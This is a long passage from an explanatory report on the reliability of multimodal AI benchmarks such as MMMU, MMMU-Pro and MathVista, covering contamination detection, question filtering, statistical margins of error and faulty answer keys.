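Song and colleagues' detection method, MM-Detect, compares a model's accuracy before and after a change that should not affect the answer. For multiple-choice items, they shuffle the options so that the correct one moves. For captions, they hide a key word and ask the model to supply it, then repeat the test with the caption translated into Chinese and back. A model that memorised the original should do worse on the changed version.

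The table shows the results for models with known training data.

| Test | Added to the training data | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, options shuffled | Nothing | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| ScienceQA, options shuffled | Test items, late in training | 70.2% | 66.9% |
| ScienceQA, options shuffled | Training items | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| NoCaps, captions reworded | Nothing | 33.0% | 32.1% |
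| NoCaps, captions reworded | Test captions, late in training | 38.7% | 32.6% |

Shuffling exposed the leaked test items but removed less than half of their benefit. After shuffling, the contaminated model still scored 5.4 points above the clean one, so it had learned more than the position of the answers. Circular evaluation has the same limitation. One Qwen2-VL-7B model that Park and colleagues trained on MMStar scored 99.0% in a single pass and 92.7% under circular evaluation, compared with 62.0% and 56.0% for the clean model.

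Song and colleagues then tested 12 models without knowing which had trained on benchmark items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training items and 2.4 on its test items. They classed the larger fall as severe leakage. But Yi-VL-6B rose by 5.2 points on MMStar when they shuffled the options. Contamination can't explain a rise, so chance or a preference for certain option letters can apparently change a score by about as much as the fall they called severe. They counted a fall of as little as 0.2 points as minor leakage, though that is only three of ScienceQA's 1,340 test items.

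The method also missed a likely case. InternVL2-8B's developers had fine-tuned it on ScienceQA, yet its test score rose from 92.3% to 93.1% after shuffling. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a model if its training included shuffled options or if it generalises well enough to answer the changed questions.

Song and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into the language models' training data. LLaMA2-7B answered 44.8% of 1,000 MMStar questions correctly without images, and 25.6% when told to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. They attribute the difference to lucky guesses and treat the remaining correct answers as a sign of contamination. Guessing doesn't explain the drop well, because the model declined 238 questions and guessing among four options would have gotten only about 60 of those right, yet it lost 192 correct answers. The instruction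 must have changed other answers too, and the remaining correct ones could come from knowledge or luck.

### Changing the image and the answer

Park and colleagues change the picture so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, a speed limit sign changes from 35 to 45. GPT-4o writes a caption for a scene that fits the new answer. An image generator then redraws the picture from the caption while keeping the outlines of the original, and people discard any result that doesn't have one clear answer. Scores should stay about the same for a model that reads the image and fall for one that memorised the old answer.

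The researchers tested this on 440 items from RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes. They trained copies of two models on the test items for one or three passes, adjusting a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Original images | Changed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 52.05% | 56.36% | +4.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, one pass | 62.73% | 51.36% | −11.37 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three passes | 79.55% | 44.77% | −34.78 |
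| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 70.45% | 71.36% | +0.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one pass | 79.32% | 65.00% | −14.32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, three passes | 88.86% | 61.59% | −27.27 |

The method also flagged every model trained on a mixture of six benchmarks, including MathVista, MMMU and MMBench, as well as models trained on reworded questions.

These models were trained on test items concentrated at the end of their training. Accidental contamination would probably be more spread out among other data. To imitate that, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.82% on the original images and 50.00% on the changed ones. They count this as a detection, but the difference is only eight items and could be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the model's score on the original images, where it got one fewer item right than the clean model.

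Checking whether a model's score falls on the changed images also works best if both versions are about equally hard. On MMStar, the changed images were much easier, and the clean LLaVA model's score rose from 37.8% to 69.3%. A mildly contaminated model could improve by less than that and still appear clean, because its score would still rise. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored higher on RealWorldQA's changed images, but Park and colleagues only assume that these models are clean, so the results don't establish a false-alarm rate. The method also helps little with MMMU questions that models can answer without the image, because changing the image doesn't change what the text implies.

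Real photographs can reveal contamination, as edited ones can. NaturalBench contains pairs of photographs for which the same question has different answers. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair. The most heavily contaminated version scored 98.6% on the photographs used in training and 52.7% on their counterparts, while the uncontaminated model scored about 66% on both.

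Other researchers generate new test items instead of looking for leaked ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed Dysca, a dynamic benchmark, because most perception tests reuse images from existing datasets. *MMBench-Live* (2026) presents a benchmark that changes continuously. A model can't have memorised an item that didn't exist when its training ended, but each new set can leak after its release. Scores from different sets are comparable only if the sets are equally difficult.

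### What outsiders can establish when training data are secret

A search of the training data can prove that it contains a test item. Most companies don't allow such a search, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the item, and other causes can produce the same behaviour.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested open models for contamination with four detectors, using BLIP-2, an older model without medical training, as a check. Two of the detectors looked for unusually predictable answers. They gave the same signal for BLIP-2 as for the suspected models, so the signal wasn't evidence of medical training data.

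Another detector tests whether a model assigns a dataset a higher probability in its published order than in random orders, as it might if it had trained on the file. The detector flagged both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, but Xu and colleagues traced the signal to the way the dataset groups questions by source slide. On a public copy of another dataset, OmniMedVQA, the detector flagged all five suspected models but not BLIP-2, which is much better evidence that those models trained on the data. The test needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many commercial services don't provide.

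The fourth detector compared test images with 1.85 million published medical figures. With one image encoder, it found extremely close matches for 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a set of medical questions. The researchers inspected the 20 images with the closest matches and found the same kind of scan from different patients, with at most one uncertain case. A close match therefore does not prove that a test item was copied. *DistractMIA* (2026) instead tries to infer from a model's replies whether a particular image was in the model's training data. Even a correct positive result would not show that the model had also seen the question and answer.

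A negative result can mean that the model is clean or that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. For a detector with e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 17% of MMMU's 900 validation items and 5% of its 10,500 test items. If e is 0.1, the smallest detectable share of the validation items rises to 83%.

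The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues worked with text models, and the formula gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Calculating e also requires items known to be in the model's training data and comparable items that are not. Outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model, but they can still try plausible values of e. At e = 0.5, a leak of 100 MMMU validation items would often go undetected.

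## Repairing the tests with MMMU-Pro and item filtering

Outsiders can rarely prove that a model trained on a test, but they can remove the questions that models answer without the image. MMMU-Pro (2024), B-Clean (2026) and MMGist (2026) all do this, as MMStar did. They differ in how many models must answer a question before it is removed, which greatly affects what remains.

### From MMMU to MMMU-Pro

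*MMMU-Pro*, which shares several authors with MMMU, describes a three-step revision of that test. Its makers first gave the MMMU questions, without images, to four text-only models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B. Each model had to answer every question ten times, even if it replied that it needed the image. The makers dropped any question that at least three of the four models answered correctly more than five times out of ten.

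Luck has little effect on this rule. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random each time gets six or more of ten tries right about 2% of the time. The chance that at least three of four such models do so, which would remove the question, is about three in 100,000. A model that repeats one option gets all ten tries right if that option is correct, but even if all four models did this, luck would remove only about 5% of the questions. The rule is also lenient, because it keeps a question that only two of the models can answer.

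The makers drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 for each subject. Human experts then raised the number of options per question from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o proposed the new options, Claude 3.5 screened out irrelevant or illogical ones, and people reviewed the results twice. The experts also discarded 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

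Finally, annotators displayed each question with its options and images on a simulated screen and took a photograph or screenshot. They varied the background, font and text size. In this image-only setting, the model receives the picture and a general instruction to answer the question in it, as in MathVerse's Vision Only version.

The official MMMU-Pro score is the mean of two accuracies on the same 1,730 questions, one with ten options given as text and one with the question and options inside the image. GPT-4o scored 54.0% and 49.7%, for an official score of about 51.9%. The mean can hide near-chance accuracy in one setting. VILA-1.5-40B's official score is 25.0%, but it scored 35.9% with text options and 14.1% in the image-only setting, where random choice scores 12.4%. A four-option version, run for comparison, doesn't count towards the official score.

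### Where GPT-4o lost its points

The table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy changed from MMMU's validation set to the image-only setting. The last column gives each score corrected for the chance level beside it.

| Setting | Accuracy | Random choice | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1% | 22.1% | 0.60 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 64.7% | 24.9% | 0.53 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% | 0.47 |
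| MMMU-Pro, image only | 49.7% | 12.4% | 0.43 |

GPT-4o lost 19.4 points in all. Removing questions that text-only models can answer accounts for only 4.4 of them. Adding more answer options accounts for 10.7, and moving the question into the image accounts for 4.3.

If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed at random, fewer lucky guesses explain only about 2 of the 15.1 points it lost between the validation set and the ten-option questions. Under that assumption, lucky guesses gave it about 8.8 of its 69.1 points on the validation set and 6.8 of its 54.0 points with ten options.

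That small net figure combines two opposite changes. MMMU's validation set includes open questions, which are hard to guess, so the chance level is higher on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, where lucky guesses contributed about 11.7 points. Going from four to ten options reduced that contribution by about 5 points, nearly half of the 10.7-point fall at that step. The rest probably came from wrong options that were harder to rule out. The MMMU-Pro paper reports that models often choose the option closest to their result instead of working out a definite answer, and a longer list contains more wrong options that are close to it.

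Correcting for chance also makes the filtering look more important. Filtering accounts for about 0.07 of the total fall of 0.18, more than either later step. But only 577 of the 1,730 questions come from the validation set, so the first two rows of the table compare largely different questions. Some of the 4.4-point fall could come from that difference rather than from the filter.

The new options may suit some models better than others. A Claude 3.5 model screened them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8.7 points when the number of options increased, the smallest loss among the 22 models tested. It moved from one point behind GPT-4o to one point ahead, though one point is only about 17 questions. The paper doesn't test whether the screening helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

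No people took MMMU-Pro, so its human scores are estimates based on the answers that MMMU's 90 students gave to the 577 questions the two tests share. The makers assumed that a correct answer with a written solution would still be correct with ten options, and they treated answers without a written solution as guesses. Their middle estimate is 80.8%, and they used the same figure for the image-only setting. The estimate could be too high, because a student who got a question right by picking whichever of four options was closest to their own result might have picked a closer wrong option from ten.

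### Step-by-step reasoning and text recognition

MMMU-Pro tested each model with and without an instruction to think step by step, and reported the better result. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the instruction raised the ten-option score from 42.7% to 55.0%, a larger change than the extra options caused. A tester who leaves out the instruction could therefore get a much lower score from the same model.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning varied by discipline. GPT-4o gained 14.5 points in technology and engineering, 8.2 in science and 1.6 in art and design. LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in technology and engineering but lost 17.1 in art and design. VILA-1.5-40B did worse overall with step-by-step reasoning, which the MMMU-Pro paper attributes to trouble following instructions and keeping to the answer format.

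To check whether models could read the questions in the image-only setting, the makers asked them to transcribe the text and compared the result with the original:

text-recognition accuracy = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to match the texts / length of the longer text)

GPT-4o scored 92.3% on this measure. Telling it to write out the question before solving it barely changed its accuracy, which was 49.7% with the instruction and 49.4% without. The same instruction raised the accuracy of InternVL2-40B and MiniCPM-V2.6 by about three percentage points each.

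Models that transcribe text about equally well can differ greatly in how much their scores drop in the image-only setting. LLaVA-OneVision-72B recognized text with 87.8% accuracy and GPT-4o mini with 89.6%, but moving the question into the image lowered LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score by 14.0 points and GPT-4o mini's by only 4.7. Poor transcription is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

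Reading mistakes could still matter, because a transcription that is 92% accurate may contain a wrong digit. A model that miscopies the question will then solve the wrong problem. Giving models a correct transcription alongside the image, as in the VisTIRA experiment, would be a better test.

MMMU-Pro also examined 60 of GPT-4o's errors in the image-only setting and attributed 46% to reasoning. In one, GPT-4o focused on a picture of the First World War and chose the League of Nations, missing the context that pointed to the United Nations. Reasoning accounted for 26% of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, but the model, the questions and the format all differ, so the rise can't be attributed to the format alone. GPT-4o's replies were also shorter in the image-only setting and used more words to describe the question than to analyse it.

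### B-Clean and the role of luck

MMMU-Pro was filtered using models from 2024, and three later models answered between 45% and 50% of its four-option questions without the images. Asadi and colleagues, who measured this in their mirage study, proposed B-Clean, which uses the models under comparison as the filter. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester then removes every question that any of the models got right and compares the models, with images, on the rest. An optional step, which the researchers skipped, trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, then removes any other questions that model can answer.

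With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the models, B-Clean removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro and left 428 of its 1,730 questions. Much of this could be luck, because one correct guess by one model is enough to remove a question. A random guesser misses a four-option question three times out of four. The chance that three independent guessers all miss it is

(3/4)³ = 27/64 ≈ 0.42

Three models that only guessed would therefore remove about 58% of the questions, or 1,000, even if every question needed its image. The three actual models removed 1,302. Each added model would remove more questions by chance, and ten guessing models would leave only about 97. MMMU-Pro gave each model repeated tries at a question, which would greatly reduce this effect.

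A total of 428 questions remained. Only about 252 would have remained if each model had kept its actual accuracy without images but the models' successes had been unrelated. The models therefore tended to answer the same questions correctly, as one would expect if those questions contained usable clues or familiar facts.

The three models scored between 67.1% (GPT-5.1) and 72.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) on these 428 questions when given the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would have scored zero, so these scores are good evidence that the models use the images.

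The same procedure gave a very different result on MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on all 1,042 questions to 15.4% on the 240 that remained. The Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models may have made little use of those images. Faulty answer keys could also lower the scores, because a question with a wrong key is more likely to survive the filter.

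Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks they filtered. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1, but its lead was 1.1 points, only five of the 428 remaining questions. A new model's score on those questions wouldn't be comparable, because the filter did not remove those it could answer from the text alone. The researchers similarly caution that B-Clean is a relative comparison among the models used to build it.

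### MMGist's three filters

Yuan and colleagues built MMGist to address two further problems: questions that nearly every model solves and questions that are faulty. They audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista and BLINK, and applied three filters in turn.

| Filter | Rule for removing an item | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Five models average above 50% without the image (above 80% for yes-or-no items) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
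| Saturation | Twelve models average above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faults | Model judges and human experts find a wrong key, an ambiguous question or a scoring problem | 1,569 | 7,262 |

In the first two filters, each model answered every item eight times, so a few lucky guesses rarely remove an item. The search for faulty items began with automatic rules, which flagged, for example, items that no model solved or items where most answers matched each other but not the key. Five models then judged the 5,477 flagged items in two rounds, with access to one another's verdicts in the second. Human experts made the final decision on items that at least three models had marked as faulty.

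The faulty questions made up almost 18% of those that had passed the first two filters. If those filters removed mostly sound questions, the share in the original pool was much lower. Removing easy questions raises the share of faulty ones, because a wrong answer key also makes a question look hard.

The share of items kept after filtering ranged from 15.7% for MMMU to 96.0% for ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual puzzles. MMGist groups MMMU and MMMU-Pro under "Expert Knowledge", and the average score in that group fell from 72.9% to 40.3%. The average score in visual logic fell less, from 31.1% to 22.5%.

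Across all the benchmarks, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%. Some drop was inevitable because removing items that models usually get right lowers the average even if the items were sound. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Twenty-one models moved by at most one place. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the most, from 18th to 22nd, and GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth.

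A high correlation was likely anyway, because the 7,262 items are part of the original pool and the models range from small open ones to leading commercial systems, which most tests would rank in roughly the same order. The result still suggests that the removed items raised scores a great deal but had little effect on the models' ranking.

Yuan and colleagues also report a 78% improvement in how well the test separates models. Their measure divides the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, so it rises when the mean falls. The gap between the five best and five worst models grew by only 20%, from 26.9 to 32.3 points. If strong and weak models had done equally well on the removed items, the gap would have roughly tripled, because fewer than a third of the items remained. The filters therefore also removed many items that separated strong models from weak ones.

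The saving in cost is clearer. Running Qwen3.5-27B on all 18 benchmarks took 775 hours of GPU time, and MMGist has 69% fewer items.

### Dependence on the filtering models

A filter reflects what a particular set of models could do at the time. Yuan and colleagues expect more items to become saturated as models improve, and suggest repeating the process with newer models. But each repetition creates a new test, so we can't measure progress by comparing scores from different editions unless someone reruns the older models on the new test.

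The choice of models also matters within a single edition. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using four text-only datasets and 18 models. They used each model to remove easy items, then tested all 18 on what was left. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

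The models' ranking changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and nearly every model fell several places on the set it had helped to filter. Human annotators also agreed less often about the remaining items, so comparisons depended more on disputed answers. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the new set is.

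MMMU-Pro and MMGist each used several models as filters, which should reduce the penalty for any one of them. InternVL2-Llama3-76B, whose language model is related to one of MMMU-Pro's filters, lost 3.3 points between MMMU's validation set and the four-option version, less than GPT-4o did. Of the five models in MMGist's text-only filter, two fell in the ranking, two rose and one kept its place. Neither result suggests a consistent penalty.

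Which items are removed can still depend on the model used. Brown and colleagues ranked VSI-Bench's questions by how much easier they became after a model had trained on the rest of the test's text. When they replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only 59.7% of the top 1,000 questions remained in the top 1,000. They conclude that "there is no single correct pruned set".

Brown and colleagues also compared their filters with removing the same number of questions at random. When they removed the 100 multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set that ranked highest on the same measure, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gain from images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. But across 1,000 random removals, the gain ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the filter had no detectable benefit, which is expected if models answer MMMU questions mainly from earlier knowledge.

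Filtering worked better on VSI-Bench. A fine-tuned model scored 12.4 points higher with the videos than without them, and this gap grew to 16.7 points after hand-written rules removed 54% of the questions. Random removal left the gap at 12.4 points on average. However, the rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate test, not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

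### Changing what the test measures

Filtering changes what MMMU measures in a similar way. A text-only filter removes questions that models can answer from knowledge alone. The remaining questions better test whether a model uses images, but they cover less of the expertise that MMMU was meant to measure.

A question that models can answer from its text may also be answerable from its image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Wyoming, shown with a map that highlights the state, so a test-taker can identify the state from its name or from the map. A text-only filter would probably remove this question, even if a model could also read the map.

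Zhang, Zeng and their colleagues had people label 1,000 MMMU items by what was needed to solve them: the image alone, the text alone, either one, or both together. They then tried to predict the labels from how models' accuracy changed when the image or text was missing. A simple comparison of accuracies matched the human label for 50.3% of the items. The best method, which also analysed each item's content, matched 54.8%, while random labelling would match about 25%.

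The human labels are uncertain too, since they depend on what the annotators knew. But agreement this low means that the questions current models can answer without an image differ from those that people judge not to need one.

Benchmark makers can also repair a question instead of deleting it. For their multi-image benchmark ASTERISM, Cho and colleagues corrected 569 items and added 1,406 rewritten ones. Claude Fable 5 wrote new questions about the existing images. Each answer option combined evidence from several images, and GPT-5.6-Sol checked that exactly one option was right. Human reviewers answered 94% of the rewritten questions correctly before seeing the answer key, and judged that 98% needed more than one image.

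Rewriting keeps more of the original images and subjects in the test, but it takes more human work and still relies on judgement. Two reviewers who classified a sample of 1,000 ASTERISM candidates agreed on only 82.3% of them.

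## When a difference between two scores means something

Even on the same version of a benchmark, a small gap between two models' scores may be due to chance, faulty answer keys or how the test was run.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs MMMU-Pro but lists none of the five original benchmarks among its evaluations. On its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 88%. The OpenAI model ran at a setting labelled "Max" and the Google models at "Medium", so they may not have done the same amount of reasoning.

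Vals AI no longer runs MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on its archived *MMMU-Pro* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, with 90.64%. The table lists these results beside published scores on the five original benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score | Model | Tester or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 89% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Artificial Analysis, late 2026 |
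| MMMU-Pro, four options | 90.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Vals AI, September 2026 |
| MMMU, validation set | 71.4% | Largest system of Lee and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, 2026 |
| MMBench V1.1 | 92.8% | Highest entry | LLM Stats leaderboard |
| MathVerse, Vision Only | 87.5% | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Wizwand leaderboard |
| MathVista, testmini | 63.8% | GPT-4o (May 2024) | MathVista repository |
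| BLINK, test set | 59.0% | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Fu and colleagues |

The rows don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because the scores come from different models. Lee and colleagues tested a research system rather than a leading commercial model. The MathVista and BLINK scores come from a 2024 model, and the better of two later GPT-4o releases ranks only 78th of 93 entries on Vals AI's list.

### The margin of error on one score

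A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and another equally good set would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For items marked right or wrong, the uncertainty depends on the accuracy p and the number of items n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

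A score of 80% on MMMU's 900 validation items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 900), or 1.33 points, and a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points. If we treat two models' results as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. When the two standard errors are equal, the margin for the difference is about 1.4 times the margin for a single score.

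| Test | Items | Accuracy | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set | 900 | 80% | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| MathVista, testmini | 1,000 | 80% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 89% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

By this measure, the one-point spread between Artificial Analysis's three leading models could easily be chance.

The margins matter only for generalising beyond the test. For someone who cares only about these 900 questions, their selection adds no uncertainty, though the model may still answer differently on another run.

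### Comparing models item by item

When two models answer the same questions, a set that happens to be easy raises both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. Treating the scores as independent ignores this and makes the margin of error for the difference too wide.

A paired comparison looks only at the items on which the models disagree. If b is the number of items that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right, then

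difference = (b − c) / n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In an invented example, model A gets 738 of 900 items right (82%) and model B gets 720 right (80%). The margin of error on this difference of 18 items, or 2 points, depends on how often one model gets an item right that the other gets wrong.

| Comparison | Only A right | Only B right | Difference | 95% margin |
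|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, few disagreements | 39 | 21 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Paired, many disagreements | 99 | 81 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Treated as independent | not used | not used | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The 2-point lead is larger than the margin only if there are few items that one model got right and the other got wrong. The two totals don't show which items each model got right, so they aren't enough to determine whether the lead exceeds the margin.

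When only the totals are public, a rough rule is to assume that the standard error of a paired difference is the same as that of one model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is usually about right, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' marks. On MMMU's validation set at 80%, the margin for a difference would then be about 2.6 points instead of 3.7. Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests without images, so the rule is only a rough guide for these benchmarks.

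On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.76 points, or 13 questions. The test could not separate first place from the next five models if the results were independent, or from the next two under Wang's rule.

### Why the simple margin can be too small

The simple standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but MathVerse includes several versions of each problem. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for related items giving similar results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the simple one.

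MathVerse's main score covers 3,940 items with images, made from 788 problems. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be 1.2 points if all the items were independent, and 2.8 if a model got all versions of each problem right or all of them wrong. The real margin is probably between the two, so the score is less precise than the number of items suggests.

The simple margin already includes random variation in a model's answers, but testers can reduce this variation by asking each question several times. When comparing models, Wang usually found that it was larger than the variation from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice and averaging the scores then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half.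 No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variation from the choice of questions remains.

Vals AI asks each question once, at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words. This reduces the differences between repeated runs, but Miller advises against using temperature 0 for that purpose. In one of Miller's examples, it removes the randomness from the answers but triples the variance between questions, because a model that was right 60% of the time on a question is now always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is now always wrong. The total variance is the same as with one answer per question at an ordinary temperature.

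Without repeated runs, readers can mistake this randomness for a difference in ability. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to MMMU's validation set, a margin of error of 2.6 points should be between 4.4 and 6.5.

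Comparing many models on a leaderboard makes false alarms more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ten models therefore form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally able, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still find a difference in about two pairs on average. Someone who searches a leaderboard for a striking gap therefore needs stronger evidence than someone who chose two models to compare in advance.

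### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when most models solve most of its items, so its scores no longer separate the models. The first 14 entries on Vals AI's list score between 87.5% and 90.6%. In the MMGist audit of 18 benchmarks, nearly half of the items had an average accuracy above 90%.

The margin of error also shrinks as scores approach 100%, but this doesn't compensate for the lost differences. A model at 89% has at most 11 points left to gain, and some of those may depend on matching wrong answer keys. If every question has one correct answer, the highest score for a solver that always gives it is

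highest honest score = 1 − share of items with a wrong key

If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the items, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%, so a model at 89% can gain only 6 more points by answering correctly. A model can score above 95% by giving the same wrong answers as the key or by having memorised it. Near 95%, a better model can score lower than a weaker one because it correctly answers an item on which the weaker model matches the wrong key.

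### How many answer keys are wrong

*DatBench* (2026) audited three of the five benchmarks, along with MMMU-Pro. A team at the company DatologyAI tested 27 models with about 1 to 10 billion parameters and selected the items that all of them answered incorrectly. The team then gave GPT-5.2 each item with its answer key to judge whether the key was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the image resolution was too low. An item could have more than one of these faults.

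| Benchmark | Entries | No model right | Judged wrong key | Judged ambiguous | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, testmini | 1,000 | 59 | 38 | 41 | 48 (4.8%) |
| MathVerse | 3,940 | 608 | 185 | 141 | 234 (5.9%) |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 75 | 82 | 107 (2.5%) |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 256 | 331 | 420 (24.3%) |

These rates could be too low, because the search misses any faulty item on which at least one model matched the answer key. They could also be too high, because people didn't check the judge's verdicts the way they did for MMGist. On MathVista, the judge rejected 81% of the items that every model failed. In MMGist's pool, people confirmed faults in only 27.8% of such items, though the two audits used different models and questions.

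The MMBench row has more entries than the benchmark has questions, presumably because it counts the same question in several option orders. The 107 removed entries may therefore come from far fewer questions.

MMMU-Pro's 24.3% is a poor estimate of how many answer keys are wrong in the multiple-choice test, because DatBench probably removed the answer options, and many questions that are clear with options are ambiguous without them. DatBench removed options wherever it could, and MMMU-Pro isn't on its list of tests that had to keep them. The results also suggest that the models saw no options. If 27 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a given question about 0.04% of the time, but they all missed 49% of the questions.

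Scores on the ordinary version give another reason for doubt. Claude Fable 5.1 missed about 162 of the 1,730 questions on Vals AI's test. If all 256 answer keys that the judge rejected were wrong, the model must have matched at least 94 of them. It could have done so by picking the least bad option or recalling the published answers, but it is at least as likely that the judge made mistakes.

This audit did not cover the original MMMU or BLINK. On MMMU, experts attributed three of the 150 GPT-4V errors they examined to faulty annotation, but that doesn't give a rate for the whole test, since they looked only at answers that didn't match the key. On BLINK, two of the paper's coauthors matched the key on 95.7% of items on average, excluding the IQ test, so wrong keys and human mistakes together account for about four points.

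Degtiarev and colleagues looked for answer keys that might be wrong in MMStar, which reuses items from MMMU, MMBench and MathVista. On 134 of its 1,500 items (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. The share was 14.4% in fine-grained perception and between 4.4% and 6.8% in mathematics and reasoning.

The researchers call these items candidates because agreement between models is weak evidence that the key is wrong. The models share many mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers among items. An error in an earlier version of the audit program also hid all but 12 of the 134 candidates, because the program filled in some model answers from the key.

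Degtiarev and colleagues advise caution when the gap between two models is smaller than the benchmark's defect rate. This is sensible advice but too strict as a rule, because a wrong key often takes the same point from both models and leaves the gap unchanged. Faulty items distort a comparison only when one model matches the key and the other doesn't, so items with that pattern are the ones to check first. In the example above, with 39 such items in A's favour and 21 in B's, a person would need to inspect only 60 of the 900.

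### What changes when the test settings change

Many published comparisons use scores obtained under different settings, and these settings affect scores more than sampling error does. The table shows the measured effect of several settings on accuracy on the same benchmark.

| Choice | Benchmark and model | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation or test set | MMMU, GPT-4V | 56.8%, 55.7% | 1.1 |
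| Single pass or circular evaluation | MMBench, GPT-4V | 85.1%, 74.3% | 10.8 |
| Four options as text, or ten inside the image | MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o | 64.7%, 49.7% | 15.0 |
| Without or with a step-by-step instruction | MMMU-Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.7%, 55.0% | 12.3 |
| Reasoning mode off or on | MMMU-Pro, Grok 4 Fast | 63.4%, 72.8% | 9.4 |
| Reasoning in words or with Python programs | MathVista, GPT-4 with captions | 33.2%, 33.9% | 0.7 |
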